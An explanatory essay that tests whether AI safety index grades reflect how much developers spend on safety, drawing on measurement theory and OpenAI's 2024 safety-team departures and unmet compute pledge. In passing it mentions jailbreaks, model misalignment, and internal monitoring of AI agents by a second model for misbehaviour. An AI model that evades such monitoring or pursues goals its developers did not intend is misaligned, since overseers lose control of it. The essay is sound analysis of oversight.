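# Do AI safety index grades track how much developers actually spend on safety?

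## What would it mean for a safety resourcing grade to be valid?

An AI safety index grades the companies building advanced artificial intelligence on how they handle its dangers, including whether they test new models for hazardous abilities, what they promise to do if a test goes badly, and how they treat employees who raise an alarm. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, and no company got better than a C+. SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks the companies' written safety frameworks. On his website AI Lab Watch, which he last updated in September 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman assessed what the companies do to avert catastrophe. A research centre at Stanford University has published an index of how open the companies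 are about their models.

In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute says the grades are meant to put reputational pressure on companies, and it hopes policymakers and the public will use them to tell real precautions from empty promises. The most visible readers are journalists. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the latest edition for a general audience, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* described it as more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. That description suggests that corporate buyers also use the index, though none of this evidence shows that anyone has acted on a grade.

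A reader who sees that xAI got an F will probably conclude that xAI puts little into safety. The institute meant something close to that. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its first recommendation to the company was to build one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, got a slightly higher grade in one domain because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. So judgments about resources affect the grades, although none of the index's 37 indicators is named for resources. Outsiders can try to check whether those judgments are right.

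### What resourcing is, and why outsiders rarely see it

Resourcing means the staff, computing power and money that a developer assigns to safety work. A resourcing grade is any published score, or part of one, that is presented as reflecting these resources, whatever it is called.

Staff are the most familiar part of safety resourcing. Computing power can matter as much, because researchers need chips to study how a large model misbehaves, and product teams want the same chips. Money pays for staff and chips, as well as outside testers and academic grants. The attention of senior people is also a resource, but there is no unit for measuring it. A large, well-equipped safety team can still lose every argument about a release date. The institute, for instance, advises OpenAI to take away its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and hiring more researchers would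 not address that concern.

Companies choose what to publish about their safety resourcing. The institute's 2026 survey asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and give an approximate number of full-time equivalents, or FTEs (a count in which two half-time people make one). Four of the nine companies never returned the survey. Of the five that did, OpenAI listed team leaders and areas of work, Anthropic and Meta named teams and supplied links, and Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". It described those people as working on immediate product safety, such as stopping jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's rules), so a critic who counts only long-term research might not count them.

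The available figures tend to measure something other than a company's spending on safety. In the same survey, OpenAI pointed to a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit arm, which plans to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. The commitment covers curing disease as well as what OpenAI calls AI resilience, and the money is the foundation's, so nobody can work out from it what the company spends on keeping its own models safe. The institute also concedes that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, because they rarely disclose it. More generally, it admits that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

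### Terms from the science of testing

Examiners and personnel psychologists have long faced a similar problem. They have a score that is easy to collect, but they want to know about something harder to observe. They check the score against a *criterion*, an independent measure of what the score should reflect. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society of industrial and organizational psychologists, gives absenteeism, turnover and job performance as common workplace criteria. For a university entrance exam, the obvious criterion is the marks students go on to earn.

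*Criterion validity* is the degree to which the score agrees with the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe the usual procedure: give the test, obtain the criterion independently for the same people, and compute the correlation, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. If the criterion comes later, as with entrance exams and first-year marks, the study tests *predictive* validity. If the two come at about the same time, it tests *concurrent* validity. Their example of a concurrent study is a multiple-choice spelling test proposed as a substitute for dictation. The new test should not replace dictation unless the pupils who do well on one also do well on the other. For a safety index, comparing this year's grades with this year's safety staffing would be a concurrent study, and comparing them with next year's staffing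 would be a predictive one.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another rater makes it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give the example of a student who takes a test twice and gets nearly the same score both times. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines it more generally as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. For a panel of judges, the natural replication is another panel, so xAI's F is reliable if seven other experts with the same evidence would also have given it an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far its own seven experts agreed with one another. A reliable measure can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy. But a grade that depends on who happened to sit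 on the panel is no use for checking anything.

The fault to watch for with safety grades is *criterion contamination*, which arises when graders have already seen the criterion or when the grade and the criterion draw on the same source. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee did brilliantly on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions at work. The rating and the test score will agree partly because the supervisor knew the score. With AI companies, the knowledge usually travels from the criterion to the grade instead. The institute's panel reads news reports as part of its evidence. If a newspaper reports that a safety team has lost half its staff and the panel marks the company down, the grade and the event agree because the panel read the report. The panel has done nothing wrong, and its grade may well be right. But the agreement doesn't show whether the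 grade would have fallen if the company had kept the losses quiet, which is when an outsider would need the grade most.

The institute presents its grades as judgments of safety practice in general, but it is fair to test them as a measure of resourcing if people read them that way. The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, not of the test itself. It also requires anyone who interprets a score in a new way to justify that interpretation. A grade could be an excellent guide to the quality of a company's written safety framework and a poor guide to how many people work on safety. A policymaker who uses the grade to judge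 staffing therefore needs evidence that it tracks staffing.

*Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991) reports that studies comparing test scores with training grades or supervisor ratings have long been central to justifying the use of tests to select civilian and military personnel. There is a more specific reason to check safety grades, because they rest in good part on what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute reports on its own website that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable proxy for what those companies do, and the grades may be unreliable for the same reason.

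### Amount, share and disclosure

"How much a company puts into safety" has at least two meanings. It can mean the *amount*, which is the absolute quantity of staff, computing power or money, or the *share*, which is that quantity as a fraction of the company's total. A grade can instead track *disclosure*, which is what the company lets outsiders know about either. Two invented developers, Larch and Wren, illustrate the distinction.

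| | Larch | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 4,000 | 300 |
| Technical staff who work on safety | 120 | 30 |
| Share on safety | 3% | 10% |
| What it publishes about safety staffing | Team pages and a headcount | Nothing |

Larch ranks first on amount, with four times as many safety staff as Wren, but Wren's share is more than three times Larch's. Larch also discloses far more, and a panel working from public documents might well give Wren an F for having no visible safety team. If Wren published its figure of 30 a year later and Larch took down its team pages, their order on disclosure would reverse, even though neither company had hired or moved anyone. If Larch instead doubled its technical staff to 8,000 and kept its safety staff at 120, its share would halve to 1.5%, but its amount and disclosure would not change.

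Whether amount or share matters more depends on what the grade is for. If it takes about 20 people to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a company with 30 safety staff can do the work and a company with five cannot, whatever their shares. Share is the better sign of priorities, and probably the better guide wherever safety work grows with the number of models and products. The institute's grading scales set absolute standards regardless of company size, which seems closer to grading amount. But its reviewers choose their own weights, so a reviewer who cares about priorities could be grading share without anyone knowing.

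The index openly rewards disclosure. One of its six domains is information sharing, which includes an indicator for whether a company completed the Future of Life Institute's survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the previous edition as a win for transparency because five leading companies had answered. Rewarding openness is reasonable, and becomes a problem only when someone reads the result as a measure of resourcing. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a parallel from schools. A test on which coaching raises scores has some validity as a measure of ability if the coaching also makes pupils better at their school work, but it is a poor measure if the coaching improves only their test-taking. The institute lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and for several companies the list begins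 with publishing a safety framework. A company that follows this advice has made a real improvement, but it may have no more safety staff than before.

### Two tests that an outsider can run

Nobody outside the companies has a complete record of resourcing, so no fully adequate criterion is available. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out how scores should behave if they measure the quality in question, then checking whether they behave that way.

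An *event test* checks whether a grade moves in the expected direction after a known change in a company's resourcing. The obvious event to use is the series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024. Cronbach and Meehl cite a precedent from psychology: Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning. Similarly, after a safety team loses people, the grade for existential safety should fall, because that domain includes technical safety research. The grade for current harms, which rests on evidence such as benchmark scores and watermarking, should stay roughly the same. If all the grades drop together, the panel is more likely reacting to bad press than to staffing.

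A fall in the right place would be only modest evidence that the grade is valid, because the panel will usually have read about the departures. If the grade didn't change, that would be stronger evidence against it, except in two cases. The company may have replaced the people who left, so there was no lasting change to detect. Or it may already have had the lowest possible grade, which could not fall further (a *floor effect*). Six of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest edition have an F for existential safety, so their grades in that area could not fall even if they dismissed all their safety researchers.

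The *headcount comparison* is a study of concurrent validity. It counts each company's safety staff from professional profiles and the author lists of research papers, then checks whether companies with more safety staff have better grades. It can be run separately on amount and share, which an event test can hardly separate because departures usually lower both. However, a headcount is an incomplete criterion. It leaves out computing power and money, a fault SIOP calls criterion deficiency, and it misses people who keep their profiles vague. If grades and headcounts disagree, the fault could lie with either of them or with the assumption that they measure the same thing, and Cronbach and Meehl point out that the correlation alone cannot settle which. Disagreement would lower confidence in the grades as a guide to staffing, but it would not prove them wrong.

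Agreement between the grades and a headcount is also somewhat suspect if the headcount comes from author lists, because the institute's panel grades companies partly on the same published safety research. A company that publishes a lot will look good on both, even if a rival employs more people who publish less. Counts from professional profiles are less exposed to this problem, so agreement with them would be stronger evidence. Even then, the match should be rough. In another case that Cronbach and Meehl cite, Thurstone and Chave checked a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing churchgoers with people who stayed away. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the questionnaire, but nobody expected a perfect fit, because some people who think warmly of the church don't attend. Similarly, some companies will achieve a lot with a small safety team, and a grade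 for safety practice that followed headcount exactly would not give them credit for it.

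## Which published grades reflect how much developers put into safety?

The Future of Life Institute does not grade resourcing separately, and outsiders cannot derive a resourcing grade from the grades it publishes. Its index uses evidence about staff, money and research output in several places, mostly in the domain called Existential Safety. Reviewers weigh that evidence together with evidence about strategy and internal monitoring, then give a single letter grade covering all of it. Outsiders can still find where the index uses the resourcing evidence and work out how much it could have affected the grades.

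The Future of Life Institute encourages people to read its index as a measure of resourcing, so that reading is understandable. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the first criterion for choosing what to grade was "revealing substantive differences in companies' investments and priorities". Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) attributes Anthropic's lead partly to "substantial investment in technical safety research". But in that edition's survey, Anthropic named its safety teams and did not say how many people worked in them. The institute presumably judged the investment mostly by the research it produced.

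### How evidence becomes a letter

The Future of Life Institute's staff first choose *indicators*, the practices on which they will collect evidence. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had 42 indicators for six companies. The July 2025 edition had 33, and the number has since risen to 37, for nine companies. For each indicator, the staff gather public documents, news reports and survey answers and arrange them by company in grading sheets, with one set of sheets for each of the six domains.

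Reviewers read the sheets and give each company one letter for the whole domain. Nobody grades the indicators one by one. The form at the end of the Existential Safety sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a single box per company, with room for a comment, although that domain has four indicators:

- *Existential Safety Strategy*: whether the company has published a credible plan for keeping very capable AI under control.
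- *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions*: whether it watches for misbehaviour by models that its own staff use.
- *Technical AI Safety Research*: whether it publishes research relevant to extreme risks.
- *Supporting External Safety Research*: whether it helps outside researchers with money, mentoring or access to its models.

Only the last two have much to do with resourcing. Each reviewer decides how much they count, because the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

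A change in resourcing might have little effect on the overall grade. If every reviewer gives the four indicators equal weight, technical safety research makes up a quarter of one domain, and the domain makes up a sixth of the total, so the indicator's share is 1/24, or about 4%. If reviewers' opinion of a company's research fell from an A to an F and nothing else changed, the company's overall score would fall by 4/24, or 0.17 points. In July 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points, so even the largest possible drop in this indicator would have closed less than half of that gap.

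Equal weights are an assumption. A reviewer who thinks published research is the only solid evidence in the domain could base the whole domain grade on it, which would raise its share of that reviewer's overall verdict to a sixth. Another reviewer, who thinks no amount of current research makes up for the lack of a plan, could ignore it. The true weight is between zero and 17% and probably differs from one reviewer to the next. The institute doesn't publish the individual grades that might help to estimate it.

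The weights can also change when the panel's membership changes. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute had a selected subset of its panel grade existential safety, and at least four reviewers graded each domain. The full panel had eight members in December 2025 and seven in July 2026, one of them new. The institute fairly describes the panel as largely unchanged. But with perhaps half a dozen people grading a domain, replacing one who cares about research output with one who cares about strategy could change a score even if no company has changed what it does.

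The published letters also lose some detail because the institute appears to round averages down. An average of 0.65 is still an F, and a D- starts at 0.7. For existential safety in December 2024, xAI averaged 0.35, Meta 0.17 and Zhipu AI (a Chinese developer that now calls itself Z.ai) zero, and all three got an F. Since an F counts as zero, xAI and Meta must each have received a higher grade from at least one reviewer. The numerical scores, where the institute prints them, are therefore better than the letters for testing the grades.

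The first edition also nearly included an adjustment for company size, which would have affected whether the grades reflect the amount a company puts into safety or the share of its resources. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that xAI and Zhipu would get a bonus of a third of a grade step as "smaller runner-up firms", according to the sheets in its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a fuller printing of the same edition. The institute later dropped the bonus for simplicity and reports that the ranking was the same either way. But because reviewers graded expecting the bonus, they had less reason to be lenient with small companies themselves, so the December 2024 grades may be slightly harsher on xAI and Zhipu than they would otherwise have been.

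### The scale is about plans

The Future of Life Institute gives reviewers a short description of each letter grade to keep their grading consistent. In its July 2026 sheets, the descriptions for existential safety are nearly all about strategy, and no grade depends on how many people work on safety or what resources they have. An A requires a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy" with quantitative safeguards and research plans. A C is for a basic strategy with "general preparedness and research focus". An F means that the company has no credible strategy, lacks safeguards, or adds to the risk of catastrophe.

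A reviewer who follows the scale closely could therefore give a low grade to a company that spends heavily on safety research but has no convincing plan for controlling the systems it hopes to build. Something like this seems to have happened to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They account for 114 of the 127 safety papers on the institute's list, but the institute found no explicit strategy for ensuring control at any of them, and none got better than a D+. The scale measures whether a company's preparations are adequate to the danger, so even a correct grade can reveal very little about whether the company employs 20 safety researchers or 200.

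The guidance on strategy mentions resources once. The institute tells reviewers to see a strategy as a sign of readiness if it is well defined and has, among other things, clear governance and resources to support it, so reviewers may take resources into account there too. But the evidence that follows consists of summaries of policies, blog posts and research agendas, with hardly any information on the resources behind them. One exception is OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. The same $7.5 million appears again under support for external research, so a careless reviewer might credit it twice.

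### Papers as a stand-in for resources

Of the 37 indicators, *Technical AI Safety Research* comes closest to measuring what a company puts into safety. The Future of Life Institute justifies it partly by saying that such research "reflects a meaningful investment" in understanding and reducing the risks. The sheet, however, contains a count of publications. They qualify if they are plausibly helpful for averting large-scale harm from misuse or from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Qualifying work includes research on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Papers on hallucinations and the documentation that accompanies a model's release do not count.

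| Company | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Existential Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 each | F |

The three companies with the most papers have the three best grades, as one would expect if the panel took the counts seriously. But those three have also published the most detailed thinking about control, so the pattern fits a panel that looked only at strategy just as well. Something besides the count seems to have affected the grades, because Google DeepMind has 12 more papers than OpenAI but a lower grade, and Meta has nine papers but the same grade as the companies with none. With nine companies, six of them on the same letter, no statistical method could work out from these grades how much weight the panel gave to one indicator.

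A paper count is also only a rough guide to staffing. It counts a short paper by two people the same as a year-long project by a large team. It also leaves out work that companies don't publish, including much of the routine work of testing models and building safeguards. Z.ai told the institute in 2026 that more than ten technical staff worked in its safety centre, but it has no papers on the list. xAI reported four safety staff in 2025 and has no papers on the list either.

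The number of safety papers a developer publishes in a year is also an unreliable measure of what it put into safety that year, because papers often come out months after the work is done and researchers who are leaving may hurry to publish what they have. The institute lists two safety papers from OpenAI in 2023 and 12 in 2024, the year many of its safety researchers left. The count alone would suggest that OpenAI put far more into safety in 2024 than in 2023, but the rise doesn't mean that the departures did no damage.

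The definition of a safety paper has also changed between editions. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute relied on a literature review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for work that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Its own staff searched by hand for the other companies' work. They found 21 items in two of Meta's publication lists, many of them about problems with Meta's existing products, and one English-language paper by Zhipu about training a model on human feedback. The July 2026 table lists nine papers for Meta and none for Z.ai. The newer count uses a stricter definition and starts in 2023, so the lower numbers don't show that either company's research declined.

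The zeros for Chinese companies may also be too low. The Future of Life Institute warned in July 2025 that language barriers might affect how it assessed non-English sources, so a team that publishes mainly in Chinese could do a fair amount of safety work that doesn't appear in the table.

### When the sheets did include staff numbers

In the December 2024 sheets, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers information about safety staff as well as a paper count. It cited a report in *Fortune* that 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) had left that year. It added that OpenAI had since disbanded another team, which had worked on AGI readiness. It put Google DeepMind's existential risk team at 30 to 50 staff. It also warned reviewers that the number of publications is "a crude measurement".

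This was real evidence of resourcing, and a reviewer could hardly have missed it, but it covered only two of the six companies. Anthropic got the best grade in the domain, yet the entry on its research contained no staff figure, so the panel could not have used the sheet to compare team sizes when it ranked Anthropic above Google DeepMind. The more serious problem is criterion contamination, because the panel saw the numbers on OpenAI's departures when it graded. OpenAI's D- for existential safety may partly be a response to those numbers.

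The departures also came up under Governance and Accountability, where OpenAI got a D+. Reviewers praised its original nonprofit structure but worried about recent changes, including the disbanding of safety teams. An event test that checks only the existential safety grade after a loss of staff is therefore a little too narrow for this index. The governance grade could also fall because of the same loss, or because of OpenAI's plans to become a more conventional company, which reviewers mentioned alongside the disbanded teams.

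### Help for outside researchers

*Supporting External Safety Research* is the only indicator in the domain that regularly includes sums of money. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI with $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that provides funding, with its own researchers as mentors. Anthropic and OpenAI also give outside researchers free use of their models, typically worth up to $1,000 per project or account. The institute found no mentoring scheme or grant programme for safety research at any of the other six companies.

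These figures are useful, but they only cover what companies give to others. A company might fund academics generously and keep a tiny safety team of its own, or do the reverse. The amounts are also often missing. The 2024 sheets list Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as contributors to the same industry safety fund, each marked "amount unknown".

Companies also earn credit on this indicator for publishing model weights, which requires no safety spending. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all do so, and the institute notes that this gives researchers "de facto deep access". Outside researchers do benefit, but companies release weights for commercial reasons and would do so even if nobody studied safety. Reviewers in the first edition criticised Meta for the same practice under Current Harms, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Releasing weights can thus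 raise one domain grade and lower another, and neither change reflects how much the company puts into safety.

### Asking the companies

Asking companies would be the most direct way to measure resourcing, and the institute has asked about safety teams and their full-time-equivalent staff in each of its last three surveys. It sensibly instructs companies to count only researchers and research engineers, count each person once, and distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

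That last distinction matters because people often mean different groups when they discuss safety staffing. A *narrow* count includes only researchers on alignment and extreme risk, while a *broad* count adds people who build product safeguards, monitor misuse, or work on policy and security. The survey question falls between the two because it includes technical staff on product safety but not policy staff. The answers from the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions are as follows.

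| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No survey returned | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Named leaders and areas, no number | Named leaders and areas, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey returned | Blank | Blank |
| xAI | Three plus one | Blank | No survey returned |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | Confidential | "20~30" | "10+" |
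| Meta | No survey returned | No survey returned | Named teams, no number |
| DeepSeek | No survey returned | No survey returned | No survey returned |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No survey returned | No survey returned |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No survey returned |

Companies returned 13 surveys over the three editions, and only three gave a staff number. None of those three came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have the best grades and, by most outside counts, the largest safety teams. So the survey cannot be used to check the grades at the top of the ranking, where readers are most likely to want to compare companies.

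xAI's answer is the most informative of the three. It told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that three people worked as safety engineers and one on product safety. The three had a mixed job, which took in fundamental research as well as practical improvements such as classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) and protection against jailbreaks. On a narrow count, then, xAI had at most three safety researchers, and possibly the equivalent of one or two. The admission is to its credit in a way. A company that wanted to look good could have left the box empty, as xAI itself did five months later.

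Z.ai's answers are harder to interpret. The company declined to answer in July 2025 because it considered the matter confidential, then reported 20 to 30 people in December and "10+" in July 2026. The last two figures cover different teams. In the Future of Life Institute's December survey, Z.ai counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and most of that work aims to make the model more capable and pleasant to use. In July 2026 the company counted only its safety centre. The lower figure may well exclude people who never worked mainly on safety rather than reflect a cut in safety staff, and "10+" sets no upper limit.

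Even a full answer to the staffing question would give only the number of safety staff, not the company's total technical staff, so readers couldn't calculate the share working on safety from that answer alone. An outsider could look for the total elsewhere, but the two figures might count different kinds of employee. The questions on safety practices and teams don't cover computing power or budgets.

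Reviewers receive the survey answers along with the grading sheets, so they could have used the staffing numbers, but no indicator clearly covers them. The July 2026 sheet on technical research lists papers by company and year and has no line for staff. Companies do get credit for returning the survey, and in 2024 the Future of Life Institute deducted a full grade step from the transparency grade of companies that chose not to engage. Google DeepMind got credit for taking part in the last two surveys it returned, although it left the staffing question blank. If the institute scored that answer separately, companies would have a stronger reason to give a number, and perhaps also a reason to inflate it.

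### Traces of spending in other domains

Signs of investment also appear in domains that are supposed to measure something else. Under Risk Assessment, reviewers in July 2025 took the dangerous-capability tests at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as a sign of substantial investment. One reviewer criticized "minimal overall investment" in outside evaluations across the industry. This kind of testing is expensive, so a company that does a lot of it must be spending money on it, but the grade depends on how good the tests are.

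In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 sheets, Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and Anthropic got a C+, although Meta had probably put at least as much effort into trials of human *uplift*. These trials test whether people do better at a dangerous task when a model helps them. Meta ran one on cyberattacks with 62 volunteers from its own staff and another in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack. Anthropic's trial on biological questions had 30 participants. According to the sheet, Meta's descriptions didn't mention removing the model's safeguards for the test, which matters a great deal when anyone can download the model and remove them. The reviewers also had other evidence to consider, and they were right not to reward the number of participants for its own sake.

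The indexes show almost nothing about how much computing power developers use for safety. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. A second model, one of its most capable, reads each agent's full record of messages and reasoning at the highest effort setting and raises an alert if something looks wrong. This must use a noticeable amount of computing power that OpenAI could have used for something else, but the company gave no figure. A reviewer can therefore give credit for the practice under the internal monitoring indicator without knowing whether it uses a hundredth of OpenAI's chips or a hundred-thousandth.

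### AI Lab Watch supplied the same papers

Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch assessed, among other things, how much each company was boosting safety research. To do this, he compiled a list of the companies' relevant publications. His assessment is closer to a grade for safety resources than anything the institute publishes, but it also relies on output and on what companies choose to release.

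The institute added Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch tracker to its Existential Safety domain in July 2025, and the July 2026 paper counts still rely on it. If both assessments rank Anthropic's research first, that is partly because they counted the same papers, and any paper Stein-Perlman overlooked is missing from both. Their agreement would be some evidence that the judgments are sound, since two sets of people drew the same conclusion from similar evidence, but little evidence that the papers reflect what the companies put into safety. Comparing the institute's grades with a count of safety staff taken from these papers' bylines has the same problem.

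The list also changed compilers partway through. Stein-Perlman's data end in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute has extended the list to the end of May 2026 and added five companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai. A paper is included if it is "plausibly helpful" against large-scale risks, and two careful people could easily disagree about which papers qualify. A rise or fall in a company's count after mid-2025 might therefore be due to the change of compiler. The first edition avoids this problem because it used the think tank's review instead, but that review covered only three companies.

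### Ratings of written commitments

SaferAI's ratings similarly overlap with those of the Future of Life Institute, which directly imported SaferAI's assessment of company safety frameworks in July 2025. By 2026 the institute was using SaferAI's indicators and evidence but leaving the scoring to its own panel. SaferAI assesses frameworks under four headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Governance is the closest to resourcing, since it covers who is responsible for a risk and whether anyone independent checks their work. But SaferAI is assessing a published document, and a company could write an excellent one with only a few staff and good legal help.

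The commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul are more explicit, because signatories promised to assign sufficient resources to carry them out. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for these commitments under Information Sharing, which it describes as measuring adherence to pledges to develop safety frameworks. That description omits the promise about resources, and nobody has said what "sufficient" would mean for a company of a given size.

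The Future of Life Institute asks companies in its survey how far they have put their safety frameworks into practice. This is perhaps the closest anyone gets to checking whether they follow through, but the institute admits that it cannot verify the companies' answers. xAI reported four safety staff in summer 2025. In the December 2025 survey, it said its framework was "substantially implemented" but did not answer the question about how many people were doing the work.

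## What is known about departures from OpenAI's and other developers' safety teams?

An outsider who wants to use a departure in an event test needs to know when it happened, whether the company's resourcing rose or fell, by how much, and how reliable the source is. OpenAI's losses in 2024 are the best documented case. The dates are firm, but estimates of the size of the losses come from former employees and anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond with its own count.

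### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI also brought in researchers from elsewhere in the company and advertised for more, so there was probably some real growth, but counting the whole team as an addition would overstate it.

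*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about six people familiar with the team, one of whom said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The pledge was also a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have met it even as the team's share of the total fell. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, an even quarter of the pledge would have been 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

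All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests, and Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

A better estimate came two years later, when four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. thezvi quotes the New Yorker passage at length in the newsletter post *OpenAI #16*.

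That is at most a tenth of 20%, and less than half of 5%. It would be consistent with the third reading, in which OpenAI did not owe most of the computing power until the fourth year. But that reading does little to defend OpenAI's handling of the pledge, because the company closed the team within the team's first year. When Leike complained, chief technology officer Mira Murati told him that the commitment had never been realistic, according to the same New Yorker passage.

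It is also unclear when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired chief executive Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share of chips. Another source said that the shortage had been there from the start. If so, the team's computing power did not fall in 2024, because the promised increase had never arrived. A grade based on announcements would then have jumped in July 2023 even though the team's resources had barely changed.

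### Who left in 2024

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kahn also reported that at least six other safety researchers, from various teams, had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

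The most useful estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half. The Future of Life Institute later passed his estimate to its reviewers.

Goldman's article allows a partial check, because it names eight people who had left, including cofounder John Schulman, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Adding Kokotajlo makes 11. He may not have counted himself or Sutskever among the 30, but the names still cover most of the 14 departures. Kokotajlo is the only source for the starting figure of 30. If the true figure was 40, the same 14 departures would be a loss of 35%, and if it was 25, the loss would be 56%. The loss was therefore large on any plausible starting figure, though it may not have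 been close to half.

Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and had left four months before he gave the estimate, although he still had friends working there. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, which neither confirms nor denies his figures. This response is weak evidence about whether they are accurate, since companies seldom publish such numbers even when they are flattering.

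Kokotajlo's estimate leaves out the people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. By October, Fortune (2024) was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone, a much bigger claim than Kokotajlo had made. It would also be wrong to add the 14 departures in his estimate to Kahn's six and the 25 reassigned staff, because the groups overlap. Some of the people OpenAI reassigned in May had probably resigned by August.

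In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. He said its staff would move to other teams. In a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, an OpenAI spokesperson supported his decision to do policy research outside industry but didn't give the size of the team, so the number of transfers is unknown.

### Why a departure is not necessarily a cut

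The size of a safety staff depends on hiring and transfers as well as departures, but Kokotajlo's figures cover only the people already there and how many of them remained. If OpenAI had found 14 replacements by August, it would have had 30 safety staff again. Keeping safety staff at the same share of technical staff could have taken far more recruits. If the technical staff had doubled in the meantime, OpenAI would have needed 60 people on AGI safety, 44 more than the 16 who remained.

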